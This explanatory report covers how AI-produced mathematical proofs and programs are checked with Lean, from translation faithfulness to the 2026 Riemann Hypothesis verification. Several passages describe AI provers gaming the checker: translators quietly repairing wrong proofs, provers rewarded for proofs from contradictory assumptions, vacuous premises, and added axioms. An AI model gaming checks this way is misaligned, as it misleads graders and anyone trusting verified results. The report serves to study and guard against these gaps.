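If c2's translator had introduced a second number without flagging it, Lean would have accepted the translated proof. The theorem is true, so this would not mislead someone who only wants to know whether it holds. But someone grading c2, or using Lean's result to label training data for a learned verifier, would record a wrong proof as correct.

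The instructions in this study asked for Lean code that compiles, which encourages repairs. Gui and colleagues suggest that translations might be more faithful if the instructions or training rewarded keeping errors in the original.

### Writing style and choosing among eight translations

To see whether wording matters, Gui and colleagues had two language models each paraphrase every problem and proof, once freely and once as numbered steps. Including the original, this gave five versions of the same mathematics. They counted a translation as fully correct if Lean accepted it and a language-model judge found that both the statement and the proof matched the original.

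The table gives percentages for the original miniF2F proofs, with Lean and the judge scoring the same translations.

| Model | Lean accepts | Judge: statement matches | Judge: proof matches | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.3 | 82.0 | 36.5 | 17.2 |
| ProofBridge | 37.3 | 71.3 | 38.1 | 21.3 |
| ProofFlow | 26.6 | 42.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.7 | 57.4 | 40.2 | 1.2 |

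The judge rejected more than 60% of the Gemini translations that Lean accepted. The judge can also make mistakes, though it agreed with one of the researchers on 94 of 100 statements and 90 of 100 proofs.

Paraphrasing changed the scores and sometimes the ranking. ProofBridge scored 4.1 points above Gemini on the original text but below it on all four paraphrases. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B rose from 1.2% to 12.7% on one paraphrase. Much of the variation is chance, however. Two ProofBridge translations of the same miniF2F text differed in whether they were fully correct 18.4% of the time, and translations of two different versions differed 20.1% of the time. Style therefore had a small effect compared with randomness, at least for the three models in that comparison.

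Best-of-n can exploit this kind of randomness. Gui and colleagues sampled eight ProofBridge translations of each text and took the first that Lean accepted. The share of texts with an accepted translation rose from 37.9% to 87.3% on miniF2F and from 33.7% to 80.8% on MATH-500. If every text had the same chance of success on each draw, eight independent draws would have given about 98% and 96%, so some proofs are much harder to translate than others.

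The share of fully correct translations also rose substantially, but the choice of wording still mattered. On miniF2F, the share of pairs of versions in which only one translation was fully correct rose from 20.2% to 24.7%.

When the translator succeeds on 87% of correct proofs, a failed translation is stronger evidence that a proof is wrong. In the earlier calculation, a failure would lower the chance that the proof is correct from 50% to about 11%. But extra attempts also give the translator more chances to repair a wrong proof, so a success becomes weaker evidence that the original proof is correct.

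Lean can't choose the most faithful of several translations it accepts, so a person or a learned judge has to. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) took an earlier approach, using a learned verifier to pick the translation most likely to compile. It describes two such verifiers, one trained on Lean's feedback for each step and one on the final result alone. These labels show whether a file compiles, so training on them doesn't reward a verifier for recognizing a faithful translation.

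### Expert review of a classroom system

LeanSide, a system built at Berkeley to check students' proofs, tries to preserve the students' mistakes when translating their proofs into Lean. It splits a proof into small claims and writes each one as a separate Lean statement before looking for proofs of the statements. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (*LeanSide*, 2026) tested it in 23 sessions with students from a linear algebra course, and experts reviewed every translation.

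The experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 wrong ones, so a translation was about ten times as likely to be unfaithful on the steps that the check was meant to catch. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the matrix dimensions didn't fit. Lean wouldn't accept even the statement of such a step, and the program that repairs compilation errors also fixed the student's mistake, although it had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

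LeanSide also rejected correct work, marking 40 of the 1,020 correct steps with faithful translations as wrong. Errors at this rate add up over a proof of about eight steps. Of the 56 fully correct proofs, it reported an error in 11 and called four others incomplete. Sometimes the student had used an unusual strategy that the system's prepared library of facts didn't cover. In other cases the student had written P = UΣV without giving the matrices' dimensions, and the translation treated them as ordinary numbers.

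LeanSide accepted one wrong step whose translation was faithful, because it had classified the step as a restatement of something already known, and it doesn't check restatements.

To expose bad translations, a language model turns each Lean statement back into English without seeing the student's text, and the student can then compare the two. Students agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful steps and 83% of the unfaithful ones, so they missed about one unfaithful translation in six, even in their own proofs. LeanSide covered only 14 questions, and its developers had prepared supporting facts for them, so its low rate of unfaithful translations may not carry over to new material.

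### Pseudo-formalization as a middle course

Some of the benefit of a formal proof comes from its structure, since each part has explicit premises and a reader can check it alone. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep this structure but leave the proof in ordinary language. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument. The model also records which modules rely on which others, and it can compare the rewrite with the original and patch any differences.
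2. The model judges each module separately and assumes that the modules it relies on are correct.
3. Another call to the model weighs the reported errors and decides which ones matter, according to a chosen level of strictness.
4. The system repeats the whole procedure several times and rejects the proof if any run rejects it.

For c2, one module would have the premise "a and b are odd" and the conclusion "some integer k satisfies a = 2k + 1 and b = 2k + 1". Stated this way, the claim fails for a = 3 and b = 5. Barkallah and colleagues show a similar case from a hard olympiad problem. An early part of the proof shows that a set can't contain both d and −d, and a later part uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members have the same sign. The model detected the unjustified step when the two claims were side by side.

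The modular method was compared with the same model judging the original proof directly. On 200 competition proofs, both approaches found around 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the modular one flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong. The second test used 16 proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had reported 24 errors. Here precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that are reported. A single run of the modular method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, against 0.54 and 0.76 for direct judging. The difference in recall amounts to about three errors.

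Mistakes in published papers were harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 mistakes that their authors had later corrected. After eight runs, both approaches still missed roughly 40% of these mistakes, though the modular one found more. Some of its reports that matched no known mistake may point to real mistakes that the papers' authors never disclosed.

Because a language model does the checking, this approach can't guarantee correctness. An unfaithful rewrite can mislead the judge, just as an unfaithful Lean translation can. Barkallah and colleagues recommend full formalization wherever it is feasible and present their method for mathematics that formal libraries can't yet express.

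Those libraries have since grown. The company Axiom Math says its AI agents have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry, into some 16 million lines of Lean. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company's staff had described algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics.

### Statements, definitions and axioms

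Even a valid Lean proof can prove the wrong thing. Someone translating the theorem about odd numbers might put c2's mistake into the statement:

```
theorem sum_even (a : Int) (ha : Odd a) : Even (a + a)
```

This statement covers only the sum of a number with itself. Lean accepts a one-line proof that doesn't use the assumption that a is odd, and the theorem's name still suggests the intended result. Models also make this kind of substitution. When Gui and colleagues changed a number in a problem's statement, Gemini restored the original number in 77% of the miniF2F translations where they could tell whether it had.

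A faulty definition can make a theorem vacuous. Suppose someone mistakenly defines an odd number as one with `n % 2 = 2` instead of `n % 2 = 1`. No integer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 2, so no integer is odd under this definition. The statement that two odd numbers have an even sum is then vacuously true, and so is the statement that they have an odd sum. Trying to prove in Lean that 3 is odd would reveal the mistake.

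Contestants may have used the same effect in a competition to verify programs for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, at the lowest cost. The statements had the form "p implies q", which is true whenever p is false. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a short post, reports that the leading entry apparently passed by making p false throughout, though the post's writer was unsure of this explanation.

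A more direct way to get round the proof is to add an axiom. A file can declare as an axiom that the sum of two odd numbers is even and then "prove" the theorem by citing it. The kernel accepts this because it checks only that conclusions follow from the axioms. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so the new one would appear beside the standard ones. The command also shows whether the proof relies on the placeholder `sorry`.

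These gaps matter more when a prover learns by reinforcement. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the file, a proof from contradictory assumptions gets the same reward as a real one and is usually shorter. Provers trained on machine-translated statements have been rewarded for such proofs, because some translations contain contradictory assumptions. Developers can try to prove a contradiction from each statement's assumptions and discard the statement if they succeed. This removes only the contradictions that the prover can find, and it doesn't catch statements that are weaker than intended. A person has to check for those by reading each statement and the definitions it uses.

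### A fault in the kernel

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert in formal verification, published what looked like an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. Kumar's project contained a Lean proof that some number never reaches 1, but it did not name one.

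Kumar then found that the same method made Lean accept `False`, which has no proof in a sound system. Anything follows from `False`, including 2 + 2 = 5, so the proof was not evidence for or against the conjecture. The cause was a bug in Lean's kernel, which sometimes skipped a check when handling a certain kind of nested data type. Kiran Gopinathan, another researcher, reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team released a corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026).

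The usual protection against kernel bugs is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This works better than a panel of learned judges, which often share mistakes. Kernels implement the same fixed rules, so a disagreement between two of them points to a specific bug that someone can find and fix. But an error in the rules would affect every kernel.

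### Programs that meet the wrong specification

For programs, the weak point is the specification. The earlier program P3, which should return the largest number in a list, wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative. Suppose the specification requires only that no item in the list exceed the result. P3 meets it on every list, and Lean will accept a proof that it does. P3 fails if the specification also requires the result to be an item in the list.

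A single test with negative numbers would also have exposed P3, so a system that ranks programs can use tests as well as proofs.

Language models can now write proofs about real software. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a March 2026 talk by the language's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. The proof covers the Lean version but not the original C code.

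Someone still has to choose the specification. For a compression library, a natural choice is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. If that is the only requirement, a program that copies files without making them smaller also satisfies it.

Even with a good specification, a system that returns only programs with a valid proof may reject a correct program because the prover couldn't find a proof in time.

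### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

All of these concerns came up together in November 2026. The Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859, says that the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line, which would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. He released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

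Nobody could read a proof of that length. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge himself acknowledged limited mastery of some of the proof's mathematics. The question was therefore whether a formal check could replace a reader.

The next day the communities of Lean and its library Mathlib published a joint statement, endorsed by the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. It reads in part: "We have full confidence that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct". IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the English text, which sets out four criteria.

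| Criterion | What the communities did |
|---|---|
| The statement is right | Used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | Wrote the statement in a new file that depends only on Mathlib, and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools |
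| The proof is valid | Ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

The first criterion depends most on human judgement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports the work that put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib. Alpöge's theorem had to match that statement, which others had written before his announcement, so he couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

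The export matters because a Lean file can run code while it compiles, and malicious code could interfere with the check, whereas an exported proof is plain data. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound. This addresses the worry that an error in Lean's rules would affect every kernel.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published his own record of the checks and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The theorems include a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider families of functions. One independent checker accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took about three. In a third, five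 files hit a limit on the number of computation steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. To test whether the Mathlib version of the hypothesis means what it should, Sutherland also looked at whether the result yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports.

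This formal check is much stronger evidence than any learned verifier can give for a written proof. The result could be wrong only if the Mathlib statement contained a mistake that number theorists had missed, or if all the checkers failed on the same proof.

The checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge conceded that "the Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles" and said much of it might be unnecessary. He also said his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. As of 26 November, there was no conventional written proof, although Rubinstein had released a draft explaining the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and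 general acceptance by mathematicians.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release leaves more for readers to check. In the post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Mehta puts the number of manuscripts at 719. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), reports that OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

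A reader can quickly run the kernel on a manuscript's Lean proof and list the axioms it uses. Comparing the formal statement with the claim in the text takes longer, and a collection of this size contains hundreds of formal statements. The Riemann Hypothesis already had an agreed statement in Mathlib, but a new theorem often has none, so the same model may have written both the statement and its proof.

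A learned verifier can help experts choose which of the manuscripts without a Lean proof to read first, but its approval is weak evidence that a new result is correct. Mehta still described the manuscripts as claims a month after the release.
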